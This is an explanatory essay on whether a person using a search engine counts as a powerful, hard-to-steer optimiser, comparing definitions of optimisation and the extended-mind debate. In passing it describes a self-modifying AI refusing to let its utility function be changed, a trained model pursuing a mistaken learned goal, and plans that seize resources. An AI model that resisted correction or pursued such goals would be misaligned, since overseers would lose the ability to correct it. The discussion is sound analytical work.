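# Is a person with a search engine a powerful optimiser that is hard to steer?

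## The question and the ideas it depends on

Writers on AI risk use "optimisation process" to mean any process that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering and would be unlikely without it. A chess program is an optimisation process whose outcomes are board positions, with wins ranked highest. Natural selection is also one, although it has no mind. Many of these writers think the danger comes from optimisation processes that are both powerful and hard to steer. That description may already fit a person using Google, who can fix a boiler or find a supplier in another country when neither the person nor Google could have done so alone. If it does fit, people have lived alongside powerful optimisers that are hard to steer for more than 25 years, and either these are less dangerous than they sound or the danger comes from something the description leaves out.

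A concrete version of the case appears in *Steering systems*, an essay that a writer called Max H had posted by April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Max H imagines a person in a room with an internet-connected computer and written instructions that describe an outcome. The outcome could be a grocery delivery to some address, a house built there, or the eradication of malaria worldwide. The person can take a remote programming job and use the salary to hire others to do the physical work.

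How well this arrangement achieves what the instructions describe depends, for Max H, on three things:

- how capable the person is;
- how inclined the person is to follow the instructions;
- how the instructions specify the outcome, and how the person interprets whatever is ambiguous in them.

A brilliant person could read "construct a house" and build a garden shed, or could ignore the instructions and keep the wages. Max H still thinks that a person with the right incentive could achieve many of the outcomes such instructions can describe. Malaria is surely the hardest of the three examples, since governments and foundations have worked on it for decades with far more money than one programmer's salary.

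The person can also use other programs. Somebody who is bad at chess but is told to win a game can open Stockfish, a free program that plays far above human level, and copy its moves. Max H concludes that a person with a computer does at least as well as a program like Stockfish does alone. This holds only if the person can get the program and has time to consult it. A person and a tool considered as one system are called a human-tool pair, and the most common tool in such pairs is probably a search engine.

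Max H's essay argues that humanity is on track to build dangerous AI. Max H is alarmed only by systems that are strictly better than humans at bringing about real-world outcomes from the same starting set of actions, so the baseline is a smart person at a web browser. Much of the question is whether that baseline is the right one, because a person with a browser can already do a great deal that the same person could not do without one.

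No single text seems to have started the debate about whether a person with a search engine is a powerful optimiser that is hard to steer. Max H comes closest to stating the idea. Other relevant arguments come from work on optimisation, on minds that extend into their tools, on AI systems designed as tools, and on teams of people and machines.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "powerful optimisation process" goes back at least to May 2004, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a version of it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He warned readers that he was still writing "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", although these terms were misleading and "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. ("Friendly" was his word for an AI that is good for humanity.) By June, in a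 mailing-list exchange titled *Collective Volition* (2004), he was describing a Friendly AI as an optimisation process of a certain kind, without any warning about terminology.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) later described how he arrived at the idea. In 2002 he had two examples in mind, human intelligence and natural selection, and he treated them as opposites because intelligence looks ahead, while natural selection blindly plays everything out in reality. A third example came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, which involved something like an "outcome pump", a physical effect that forced a particular result to happen and so forced the events that led up to it. The effect was neither a mind nor a product of evolution. He looked for what the three examples shared and decided that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

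This history explains why Yudkowsky dislikes the usual definitions of intelligence. AI researchers often define it as achieving goals or solving problems, and he thinks the word "goal" makes people picture somebody who wants something. That picture leads them to suggest that an AI might realise its programmers had meant something else, or might need wisdom to judge between its goals, though nobody is tempted to say such things about an outcome pump.

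Yudkowsky also wanted to get past the argument over whether a machine can be "really" intelligent. In *Optimization* (2008), he claimed that the notion of a powerful optimisation process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine's outputs lead to everybody's death, the harm is the same whether or not the machine counts as intelligent. An AI with only a weak influence over the future cannot do much harm or much good. He uses "intelligence" more narrowly to mean efficient optimisation, which is the power of the process divided by the resources it uses. Natural selection is powerful but, by that standard, stupid, because it needed millions of species and billions of years. The difference between power and efficiency matters for a person with a search engine, since much of what the search engine saves is time.

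These early texts come closest to the case of a person with a search engine in a reader's comment on *Optimization*. The commenter, Will, doubted whether it makes sense to call any one process powerful, because so much depends on what surrounds it. He wrote that he might be able to build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but that on a desert island he could manage at best a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one of his reasons for saying "optimization processes" rather than "optimizer". He wrote that producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, though people concentrate a good deal of extra effort at the end of the problem. So he chose the word "process" partly to cover people together with everything they draw on. A person with a search engine fits that term easily enough, and the dispute is over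 whether such a process is powerful and hard to steer.

Under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimisation process, and offered his own as a counterexample. Another commenter, Shane, said instead that not every optimisation process deserves to be called a mind. Yudkowsky partly agreed with the objection, answering that humans in particular are "hacks" and that not everything that goes on in a mind is optimisation. This applies to a person with a search engine, who will spend some of the time reading the news rather than pursuing a goal.

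### Search engines, predictors, oracles and agents

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called web crawlers find websites and collect their contents, which the search engine uses to build an index. When someone enters a query, the engine uses the index to find matching pages and then ranks them. Ranking is difficult partly because the web probably has more than a billion sites and over fifty times as many pages (MacKenzie 2025, *The Future of Search*). Site owners can also manipulate the results. In the late 1990s, the owners of porn sites could get into the results for "skiing" by filling their pages with hidden words. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, improved ranking with PageRank, an algorithm based on counting links. It treats a link from one website to another like a citation of a scientific paper, and gives more weight to links from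 sites that themselves attract good links. Users' behaviour also helps with ranking, because someone who clicks on a result and comes straight back probably did not find what they were looking for.

People also shape the ranking in other ways. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a trade-press summary of a Google executive's testimony in an antitrust trial, lists human raters alongside click data and machine-learning systems. Google says it evaluates every possible change to its search engine before deciding whether to adopt it, and that advertisers can buy marked advertising space but not a better place in the results. These are the company's own claims, but Google's engineers, its raters and everyone who ever linked to a useful page have clearly done a lot of selecting before the user sees the list.

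The AI systems that could take the search engine's place differ in what they do. A predictor only outputs probabilities or forecasts. A weather model is a predictor, and so is a language model after the first phase of its training. In that phase, as MacKenzie describes, the model predicts the next word in huge bodies of text, and training adjusts billions of parameters to improve its predictions. An oracle only answers questions. An agent chooses actions for their expected effect on the world. People are agents for much of the day, and a program that placed a company's orders to keep its shelves full would be one too.

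A traditional search engine is closest to an oracle, because it returns a list of links for a query and then waits for the next one. The resemblance has grown since Google began placing an "AI Overview", a passage of machine-written text, above the links. A model's category also depends on what people build around it. *Steering systems* sketches a design in which a few lines of ordinary code join a predictor to a planner and a web browser, and the combination behaves like an agent even though its parts do not.

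### Three questions in one

With these terms in place, the original question comes apart into three:

1. Is a person with a search engine a powerful optimiser?
2. Is that pair hard to steer?
3. Do the answers carry over to a person with an AI predictor?

A process is more powerful the smaller the target it can hit among all possible outcomes, and researchers have tried to measure this in several ways. Steering a process means choosing the target it pushes events towards beforehand, correcting its direction on the way, or stopping it. A process is hard to steer when others cannot reliably do any of these.

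Many writers in this literature use "steer" for what a system does to the world, which causes some confusion. Max H writes of systems that steer towards outcomes, and *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes AIs that can steer the future into narrow bands, such as one where a cancer cure is printed on a piece of paper. Steering in that sense is optimisation, so from here on "steer" refers only to what people do to a system.

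How powerful a system is and how hard it is to steer are separate properties. A refrigeration plant that could cool Antarctica would be powerful, because it would produce a very improbable state of affairs, but it would be easy to steer, because anyone with access to the switch could turn it off. A cat is hard to steer even though it has little power.

Max H's three factors divide in the same way. The person's ability determines how small a target they can hit. Their willingness to follow the instructions, and the wording of those instructions, determine whether they aim at the target the writer of the instructions intended. Max H counts all three towards how well the system performs, which makes sense if performance is judged against the instructions. But a gifted programmer who ignores the instructions and saves up for a yacht is still just as powerful an optimiser, even though the writer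 of the instructions no longer has any say in what the programmer aims for.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on something besides power. His claim in *Optimization* was about an AI that could harm *or benefit* humanity, so power determines how large the effect could be, but not whether anyone would welcome it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explained why an AI might resist correction. A system that can modify itself, and that acts to maximise a fixed utility function (a fixed scoring of outcomes), will not let anyone tamper with that function, because tampering would lead to outcomes that score worse by its current function. Showing that a search engine makes a person powerful would not show that the person has anything like this property. People change their minds, need wages and mostly obey courts, though some are very stubborn.

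The question about predictors needs separate treatment because a new tool can change both how powerful the pair is and how easy it is to steer. With a search engine, the user reads pages and works out a plan. With an oracle, the user could ask for the plan. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagines a list of all the possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. It argues that most of the plans that might work would involve acquiring resources, and that most of those would do so in ways that are unfriendly to human values, because human values are complicated and take a lot of information to specify. In this example the problem arises in choosing a plan, even with no agent involved, and a user who takes the top-ranked plan lets the oracle make part of that choice. The argument rests on an intuition about what the possible plans are like,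 and nobody has such a list to check it against.

Yudkowsky had a related worry about the person in the pair. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, while discussing oracles, he observed that civilisation is already full of people "casting spells that they couldn't have written themselves". He said this had consequences, but did not call it bad. He was much less comfortable with people directing powers that no human could have invented. A search engine mostly gives its user things that someone else already knew, but a good enough predictor could supply things that nobody knew.

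## How optimisation is defined, and what each definition says about the pair

The research group Dovetail acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, although people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. Whether a person with a search engine counts as one therefore depends partly on the definition. The proposed definitions below variously consider how improbable a result is, whether a system recovers from disturbances, whether it runs a search internally, and whether it has preferences and the means to act on them.

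### Bits of optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the outcome that a process has reached, counts all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divides by the total number of outcomes. If every outcome has the same weight, the result is the chance that a random choice would have done as well. These chances are often absurdly small, so he converts them into bits with a logarithm:

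optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

A process with 1 bit of optimisation power lands in the best half of the outcomes. Each extra bit halves that share, so a process with 20 bits lands in about the best millionth.

Suppose a woman who repairs boilers needs a new supplier of brass fittings. There are 1,024 possible suppliers, and she doesn't know how their prices compare. Without a search engine, she asks people in the trade and finds the 128th cheapest. That puts her choice in the cheapest eighth, which scores 3 bits. With a search engine, she finds the fourth cheapest, which is in the cheapest 1/256 and scores 8 bits. The search engine has added 5 bits, which means the fraction of suppliers that would do at least as well is 32 times smaller. Someone picking suppliers at random, with repeats allowed, would need about 8 picks on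 average to match her unaided choice and about 256 to match her choice with the search engine. These figures are invented, and only experiments can show how much search engines help in practice.

The highest possible score in this example is 10 bits, for the cheapest company. Moving from fourth place to first would add 2 bits even if the prices differed by only a few pence, because the formula uses only rank. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several formal proposals, gives a reason for measuring more than rank. Getting the second best of three outcomes seems a bigger achievement when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

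The obvious repair, using utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is), is hard to carry out. One version measures every outcome against the worst possible one, so its answer changes if somebody adds a catastrophe that has no chance of happening. Another, based on work by John Wentworth, equates each extra bit with one extra unit of expected utility, but the size of that unit is arbitrary, and halving it doubles the number of bits. The review found no measure that avoids both problems.

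A different ranking can make the search engine's contribution negative. The company that is fourth on price might be 512th on speed of delivery, which scores only 1 bit. The company she would have found unaided might be nearby and rank 16th, which scores 6 bits. By that ranking, the search engine contributes −5 bits.

An outsider who sees only which supplier she picked cannot tell which ranking is hers. Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to guess what a person wants, then checking whether the guess predicts what they do next. Assuming that someone has a goal is useful only if it makes their behaviour shorter to describe. Without such a check, Dovetail notes, one could claim that any system was optimising for whatever happened. Someone who goes online to find out how to fix a boiler and ends up reading about octopuses has reached one page out of billions, but this is impressive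 optimisation only if they wanted to read about octopuses.

The ranking does not have to be the person's own. *Order-theoretic optimization*, also by Dovetail, cautions against assuming that a system holds the ordering that somebody uses to measure it. A researcher could score the same afternoon of browsing by the boiler repairer's ranking, by an advertiser's, or by the written instructions in Max H's room. The scores could differ widely, and a high score would not show that the person had tried to achieve the outcomes ranked highly.

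The choice of which outcomes to count also matters, though it affects the total more than the gain. Suppose the list grows to 1,048,576 companies in every trade, and all the new ones rank below the original 1,024 because they do not sell brass fittings. The unaided choice now scores 13 bits and the choice with a search engine scores 18. Both scores have risen by 10 bits, so the search engine still adds 5. We can therefore measure what the search engine adds without deciding whether bakeries and law firms belong on the list, a decision we would have to make to measure the pair's total power.

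The gain changes when outcomes have unequal weights. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, weights each outcome by how probable it would be without the optimisation, and he accepts that there is often no single correct choice of probabilities. His example is a rocket that brings samples home from another planet. One could compare the samples' safe return with all the places they could be in the surrounding space, or only with those they could reach on the same amount of fuel. The more one assumes about the rocket beforehand, the less surprising its return is. In the fittings example, the four cheapest suppliers might be famous, so that a quarter of all buyers pick one of them anyway, and half of all buyers might pick one of the cheapest 128. Finding the fourth cheapest would then be worth 2 bits and finding the 128th would be worth 1, so the search engine would have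 added 1 bit.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks that choosing these default probabilities is more or less the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a person's score for getting one depends largely on where they are, as with Will's motor vehicle and his desert island. The commenter on the review also imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but the formula gives an enormous score for pressing the first and a small score for pressing the second.

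Typing a query can take little more effort than pressing a button. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power, which other people can observe in the results, from effort, which depends on how a particular mind looks for solutions. Bits measure power in this sense, so they show how good a supplier the repairer found, but not how hard she or the search engine had to work.

People may also underrate what they do with search engines. Yudkowsky points out that a solution doesn't impress people who can see it at once, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. People underrate computer programs in the same way. Deep Blue's programmers saw the chess computer as a job they did once, and they would give all its games together no more credit than they gave the program, although the machine had to work out each game afresh. Anyone who grew up with Google probably sees no achievement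 in finding the manual for a 30-year-old boiler.

LessWrong has a reference page also called *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026. It describes optimisation as a way of viewing a process when people can predict its result more easily than its steps. Somebody playing against Magnus Carlsen, one of the best chess players in history, can predict that Carlsen will win but not where he will move next. A person with a search engine fits this description well, because a neighbour can predict that the boiler will be working by the weekend without knowing which pages the owner will read. The page keeps the bits formula, with a warning that people often can't apply the mathematics directly. It also lists newer formal work, including a December 2025 post on the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which connects bits of optimisation with bits of modelling.

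By Yudkowsky's measure, the pair is an optimisation process whenever the person is looking for something and finds a better answer than chance would give. He admits that nobody can measure optimisation power exactly for most real tasks. But for many tasks, the person surely has more of it with the search engine than without.

### Efficiency

Very wasteful methods can look good when only power is measured. A reader of *Optimization* objected that if nobody counts time, attempts or resources, the best method is usually to try everything. The boiler repairer could write to all 1,024 companies, wait months for the replies and score the full 10 bits. Yudkowsky deals with this case by dividing power by resources to get efficiency. If she spends six hours asking around for her 3 bits and two hours searching the web for her 8, her efficiency rises from 0.5 to 4 bits per hour.

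Deciding which resources to include is hard, because Google's data centres use electricity and many people spent time writing the pages she read. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, suggests that something is a resource only if using it up means giving up some other goal. By that rule her two hours count in full, but Google's index hardly counts, since her query leaves almost as much of it for everybody else. The commenter adds that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals, because a person who has achieved everything they ultimately want has no further use for the resources they saved.

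An economist might object to dividing by "resources", because hours, electricity and skill do not add up to one quantity. The alternative is a production function, which describes how output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. This suits the pair because the search engine can be treated as one input, and the person's results can be compared with and without it. People who test AI models call this kind of gain over a stated baseline "uplift".

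### Recovery from disturbances

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances on the way. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on.

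His example is a group of people building a house inside a sealed chamber, with food, materials and a blueprint. If somebody takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. But no house appears if the disturbance kills the builders or ruins the materials. A billiard table fails the test. If somebody moves one ball while the others are still rolling, nothing corrects for the change, and the balls all come to rest in different places.

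To apply this to a person repairing a boiler with a search engine, we can imagine the internet connection failing halfway through. The person might search on a phone, ask a neighbour or ring a heating engineer, and the boiler would probably still end up working. Replacing Google with a different search engine would change which pages the person reads, but rarely the outcome. Removing the page with the instructions would rarely change it either, because other pages cover the same fault.

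Some tasks depend much more on the connection. In a long outage, the person in Max H's room would lose their programming wages as well as their research. A buyer who loses the connection while looking for a foreign supplier might settle for a local one. The system has then recovered if its target was "any supplier that sells decent fittings", but probably not if the target was one of the four cheapest.

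The pair recovers from disturbances that the person notices, so convincing false information can do more damage than a broken connection. If a page gives the wrong wiring for a thermostat and the boiler doesn't start, the owner searches again. But a wrong instruction could also leave the boiler running while it slowly fills the house with carbon monoxide, and the owner would see no reason to look for another page.

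In Flint's example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom on its own, but a barrier can stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system deal with barriers. The robot also adds weaknesses, because a single flipped bit in its memory might disable it. Similarly, a search engine helps its user with obstacles such as an unfamiliar error code or a manual in German, but it adds ways to fail that an unaided person doesn't have, including outages and manipulated results.

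Flint also asks how easy it is to change a system's target. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to another place, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different spot in its valley. A tree is somewhere in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells at once. A person with a search engine is a lot like the robot. Changing "house" to "shed" in the written instructions could redirect months of work, if the person goes along with it.

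This definition and Yudkowsky's can give different results for the same event. Suppose the repairer types one careless query, clicks on the top result and happens to find the cheapest of the 1,024 suppliers. Her result scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's formula. If she would have given up had that page been offline, she is a weak optimising system by Flint's definition, because a small disturbance would have changed the outcome. Flint's test seems better for predicting what the pair will do in later searches, since the bits formula describes only the search already made.

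Even a system as simple as a ball in a valley passes the test, although only as a weak case, since Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. Dovetail accepts that such systems count and says the more interesting optimisers are agents. A bottle cap fails, even though it keeps water in a small space, because water that has already escaped does not go back into the bottle. A person with a search engine passes easily, and for many more kinds of target than a ball does.

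### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by how it works, whereas the definitions so far look at what a system achieves. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in but does not search through any possibilities. The optimiser in that case was the human who looked through possible designs and chose one that worked.

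"Risks from Learned Optimization" considers the inside of a system because it may predict what the system does in new conditions. The paper gives the example of an AI trained to reach doors in a maze where all the doors are red. The AI might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an AI that had learned to look for red things would head for those objects just as skilfully. The paper calls a trained model that does its own searching a "mesa-optimiser".

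Humans are one of the paper's examples. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people search for ways to get what they want, and some decide not to have children. They also do things that were new in evolutionary history, such as building computers. Under this definition, someone who considers cleaning the pump, replacing it or buying a new boiler, and then picks the option that looks best, is clearly an optimiser. A search engine gives that person more options and better information about each one.

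The objection is that humans may not satisfy the definition as written. Presumably no part of the brain explicitly stores an objective function that the rest of the brain tries to maximise. People want many things, some of which conflict, and often find out what they want while choosing. If the definition excludes humans, it excludes the most familiar example of a system that pursues goals. It could also exclude artificial systems that seem to pursue goals. One critic pointed to a small neural network that had learned, in a simple game, to go to the nearest key. It did no explicit search but behaved just as if its goal were to get as many keys as possible.

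Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that their real concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. They assume only that search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives. This seems a reasonable starting point for studying neural networks, whose insides researchers can at least try to examine, but it is less helpful for studying a person with a search engine.

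Read literally, the definition may fit the search engine better than its user. The engine searches an index for pages that score high on a ranking function built into its software. But its objective is only to rank pages well for a query, not to get anyone's boiler working. In Max H's room, the person's instructions are written on paper, so that pair has an explicit objective. Whether the paper counts as inside the system depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

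### Outcome influencing systems

A much broader definition appeared on LessWrong in 2025. An "outcome influencing system" is any system that has preferences and uses its capabilities to influence events in line with them. The user who proposed it wanted one term for AI systems, people, companies, governments and markets, partly because a powerful organisation with bad aims can be dangerous whether or not anyone would call it intelligent.

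Capabilities consist of skills, knowledge and access to resources. This distinction is the most useful part of the proposal here, because a single score in bits combines all three. A search engine adds mostly knowledge. It also gives the repairer access to some resources by helping her find a supplier or a shop that hires out tools. It does little for her skill at soldering, although a video might help a bit. Somebody who already knows everything relevant on the web but has no money would gain almost nothing from a search engine.

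The proposer accepts that a bottle cap counts. It makes water more likely to stay in the bottle, so in this vocabulary it has a preference about where the water is. Its capabilities are extremely narrow and fragile, because it works only when somebody has screwed it on and it cannot put itself back. *Ball+Gravity has a "Downhill" Preference* goes further and claims that a ball together with gravity has a preference for rolling downhill, and that this is the same kind of thing as a human preference. It concludes that the preference for rolling and the capability to roll may be more or less the same thing.

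The goals of a person with a search engine are fairly easy to tell apart from their resources, because new instructions can change what the person tries to achieve without changing their knowledge or bank balance. This separation is probably a better way to distinguish the pair from a ball on a hill than arguing over whether the ball "really" has preferences.

The obvious objection is that the definition is too broad. One reader liked the framework but wondered whether such a general definition loses its meaning, or at least needs dividing into smaller categories. The proposer also finds its breadth a little frustrating, but argues that it is better to include everything first and then study the differences. That may be a sensible research plan, but it makes the definition a poor test, because a person with a search engine meets it and so does nearly everything around them.

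### Powerful compared with what?

None of these definitions sets a threshold for calling a system powerful. The boiler repairer scores 8 bits with a search engine, far more than the 3 she scores alone. A large plumbing company, whose purchasing department can order samples and bargain over prices, might get the second-best deal and score 9. An AI system that could compare all 1,024 suppliers properly would score 10. Their scores are close to hers here because the scale stops at 10 bits. In a task with a vast range of possible outcomes, such as eradicating malaria, a firm or an AI system could score much higher than one person at a computer, or no higher at all.

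Max H's baseline is a person with a search engine, so by definition the pair has no advantage over it. Someone who uses the unaided person as the baseline can call the same pair powerful without contradicting him.

An optimiser's power also depends on its rivals. The user who proposed outcome influencing systems preferred "influencing" to "steering" because, when agents with similar abilities want incompatible things, they all influence the result but none of them decides it. Another suggestion on LessWrong was to compare two agents by putting them in the same world with conflicting goals and seeing whose goal is achieved. A person with a search engine might easily beat somebody without one, but would lose most of that advantage against a few million others who have the same search engine and want the same cheap flat.

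One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely things. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when somebody buys a phone designed by clever engineers. Yudkowsky answered that he defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, not as bits of power in any one domain. A search engine looks strongest on breadth, because it can help with a boiler or a visa application, while Stockfish can only help with chess.

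Even breadth does not give a single scale. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formally analyses a related sense of "power", usefulness for a wide range of final goals. It concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantial about what the agent ultimately wants. A similar problem arises when comparing a person who has a search engine with a person who has more money or more friends, because which of these is more useful depends on the goal.

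The table applies each definition to a person with a search engine.

| Definition | What it looks for | Does the pair qualify? | What would make the pair more powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of optimisation power | A result that ranks high and would be improbable by default | Yes, when the person is looking for something and does better than chance | More bits, for an agreed ranking and agreed default probabilities |
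| Optimising system | Movement towards a small target from many starting points, despite disturbances | Yes, as long as the person notices when something goes wrong | Recovery from more kinds of disturbance, and from larger ones |
| Internal search | A search guided by an objective that the system explicitly represents | Disputed, because human brains may not store such an objective | No scale in the definition |
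| Outcome influencing system | Preferences, and capabilities that serve them | Yes, but so does a bottle cap | More skill, knowledge or resources |

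## Which system is doing the optimising

Suppose the boiler repairer finds her cheap supplier of brass fittings after two hours of searching. We could say that she did the optimising alone with the search engine as her tool, or that she and the search engine did it together as one system. We could also say that there were two optimisers, because the search company tunes its ranking for its own ends while she pursues hers. She gets the same fittings on all three accounts, but the accounts differ over whose power her 8 bits measure and whose aims matter to anyone worried about the result.

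### The person alone

The simplest account treats a search engine as a tool, like a hammer. In a LessWrong exchange about whether people can build systems more powerful than themselves, one commenter remarked that a person can solve more problems with a hammer than without one. Like Will with his desert island, the commenter thought that power depends on the environment, and suggested writing the power of a system S in an environment E as P(S, E). One system is then more powerful than another only if it does better in every environment, or at least in a great many.

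If the search engine belongs to E, the repairer's score rises from 3 bits to 8 because her surroundings have improved. This fits ordinary speech, since we say that a carpenter built a shed without counting the hammer as a second builder. It also makes comparisons between people fairer, because both must have the same tools. But predicting what the repairer will manage next week requires knowing E as well as S. She carries much of E with her on her phone, so she may never have reason to measure her power without a search engine.

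### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), makes the best-known argument for counting a person and a tool as one system. It begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds including the time to find the button, or imagine it turned, which takes about 1,000. They often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so the button helps them think as well as move the shape.

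Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Their general rule, the parity principle, is that when a part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in somebody's head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

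Their other example is about beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. Twin Otto walks to the wrong street, and only the different address in his notebook explains why he and Otto go to different places.

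Many people reply that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address itself when he looks. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that nobody describes Inga as first believing that the address is in her memory and then looking it up there. She just uses her memory, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he just uses that.

Clark and Chalmers do not think that every notebook is part of somebody's mind. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

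- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are less sure that the last feature is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

### Whether a search engine qualifies

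In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their criteria for being part of a person's mind, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. Smartphones have surely made the first two conditions easier to meet. People can now search within seconds almost anywhere, and many do so before answering a simple question. A flat battery is no objection, because Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and Inga can't consult her memory while asleep.

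The trust condition is harder to meet. When Clark later considered mobile access to Google, he ruled it out because people do not automatically accept what they find. The repairer shouldn't, and she will probably compare prices and read reviews before ordering. But somebody who wants to know when a film came out may automatically accept the first date they see. A search engine could therefore meet this condition for some questions but not others.

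A search engine nearly always fails the fourth condition, because people mostly use search engines to find out things they have never known. The repairer's own spreadsheet of suppliers would do better, and Clark and Chalmers allow that some files on a person's computer might qualify.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny worries that notebooks and websites sit in a shared space where other people can tamper with them or use them to deceive, whereas the parts of a brain have evolved to work together reliably. This worry applies even more to search engines than to notebooks. Clark replies that whether a tool counts as part of a person's mind depends on how much the person guards against this in practice. If somebody began altering Otto's notebook, and he noticed and started checking every entry, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

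This reply implies, oddly, that a user who believes whatever a page says has a better claim to an extended mind than one who checks, although the one who checks will usually find a better supplier and is much harder to fool. So Clark's conditions may help us understand minds, but they are a poor guide to which pairs of user and search engine are good at getting what the user wants.

Otto's four features are also about stored beliefs, whereas the Tetris example is about a process. In Clark's later wording of the parity principle, the outside process is part of the thinking "for that time", which could be as short as one search. If the repairer thought back over everything she had read about fittings and ten likely suppliers came to mind, we would call it remembering. A search engine does something similar with pages she has never read. It could perhaps be part of her thinking for two hours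 without becoming a store of her beliefs, though Clark uses the conditions to decide what belongs to a person's cognitive system in general.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that Clark and his allies commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy" by inferring that an object is part of a thinker's mind from the fact that it is coupled to the thinker. The nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to it, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa think Clark's reasoning would make even a rock part of somebody's memory if the person always carried it, often used it and trusted it implicitly.

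Adams and Aizawa argue that a test of what makes a process thinking is missing. They propose that thinking must involve some representations that do not get their meaning from convention. The letters "WC" mean a toilet because people agreed that they would, but people cannot decide by agreement what the firing of certain neurons will mean.

They also argue that brains process information differently from consumer electronics, and that this is why brains can handle language and recognise faces while the devices on their list, including phones and personal computers, cannot. Phones can now do both. Brains and phones may still work on quite different principles, but this is no longer as easy to show by comparing what they can do.

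Clark's direct reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding. His main point, in a passage quoted in Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017), is that coupling makes a notebook a proper part of a system that thinks, without making the notebook itself think. A single neuron doesn't think either, but nobody concludes from this that neurons are not parts of minds.

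Piredda goes further and accepts the inference that Adams and Aizawa call a fallacy. She thinks we should use coupling to find out where a cognitive system ends, so Adams and Aizawa have described the theory rather than refuted it. She adds that nerves and muscles belong to one neuromuscular system, even though neither is part of the other.

Piredda's position risks what philosophers call cognitive bloat, where the mind is taken to include everything it interacts with, so she adds two restrictions. The coupling must be reliable, and what the person produces must come back as input that drives their thinking forward. Searching fits the second restriction well, because each query comes from the person's thinking and the results change what they type next. The repairer, for example, types "brass fittings", sees that most of the results are shops for home owners, adds "wholesale", notices a trade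 name she didn't know and searches for that.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams (a different Adams) and Maher also deny that the argument for extended minds commits the fallacy. But they think cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly what it does with meanings. It is hard to see how the repairer and a search engine could do this together. If a page gives the wrong price and she passes it on, only she will have to apologise to the customer.

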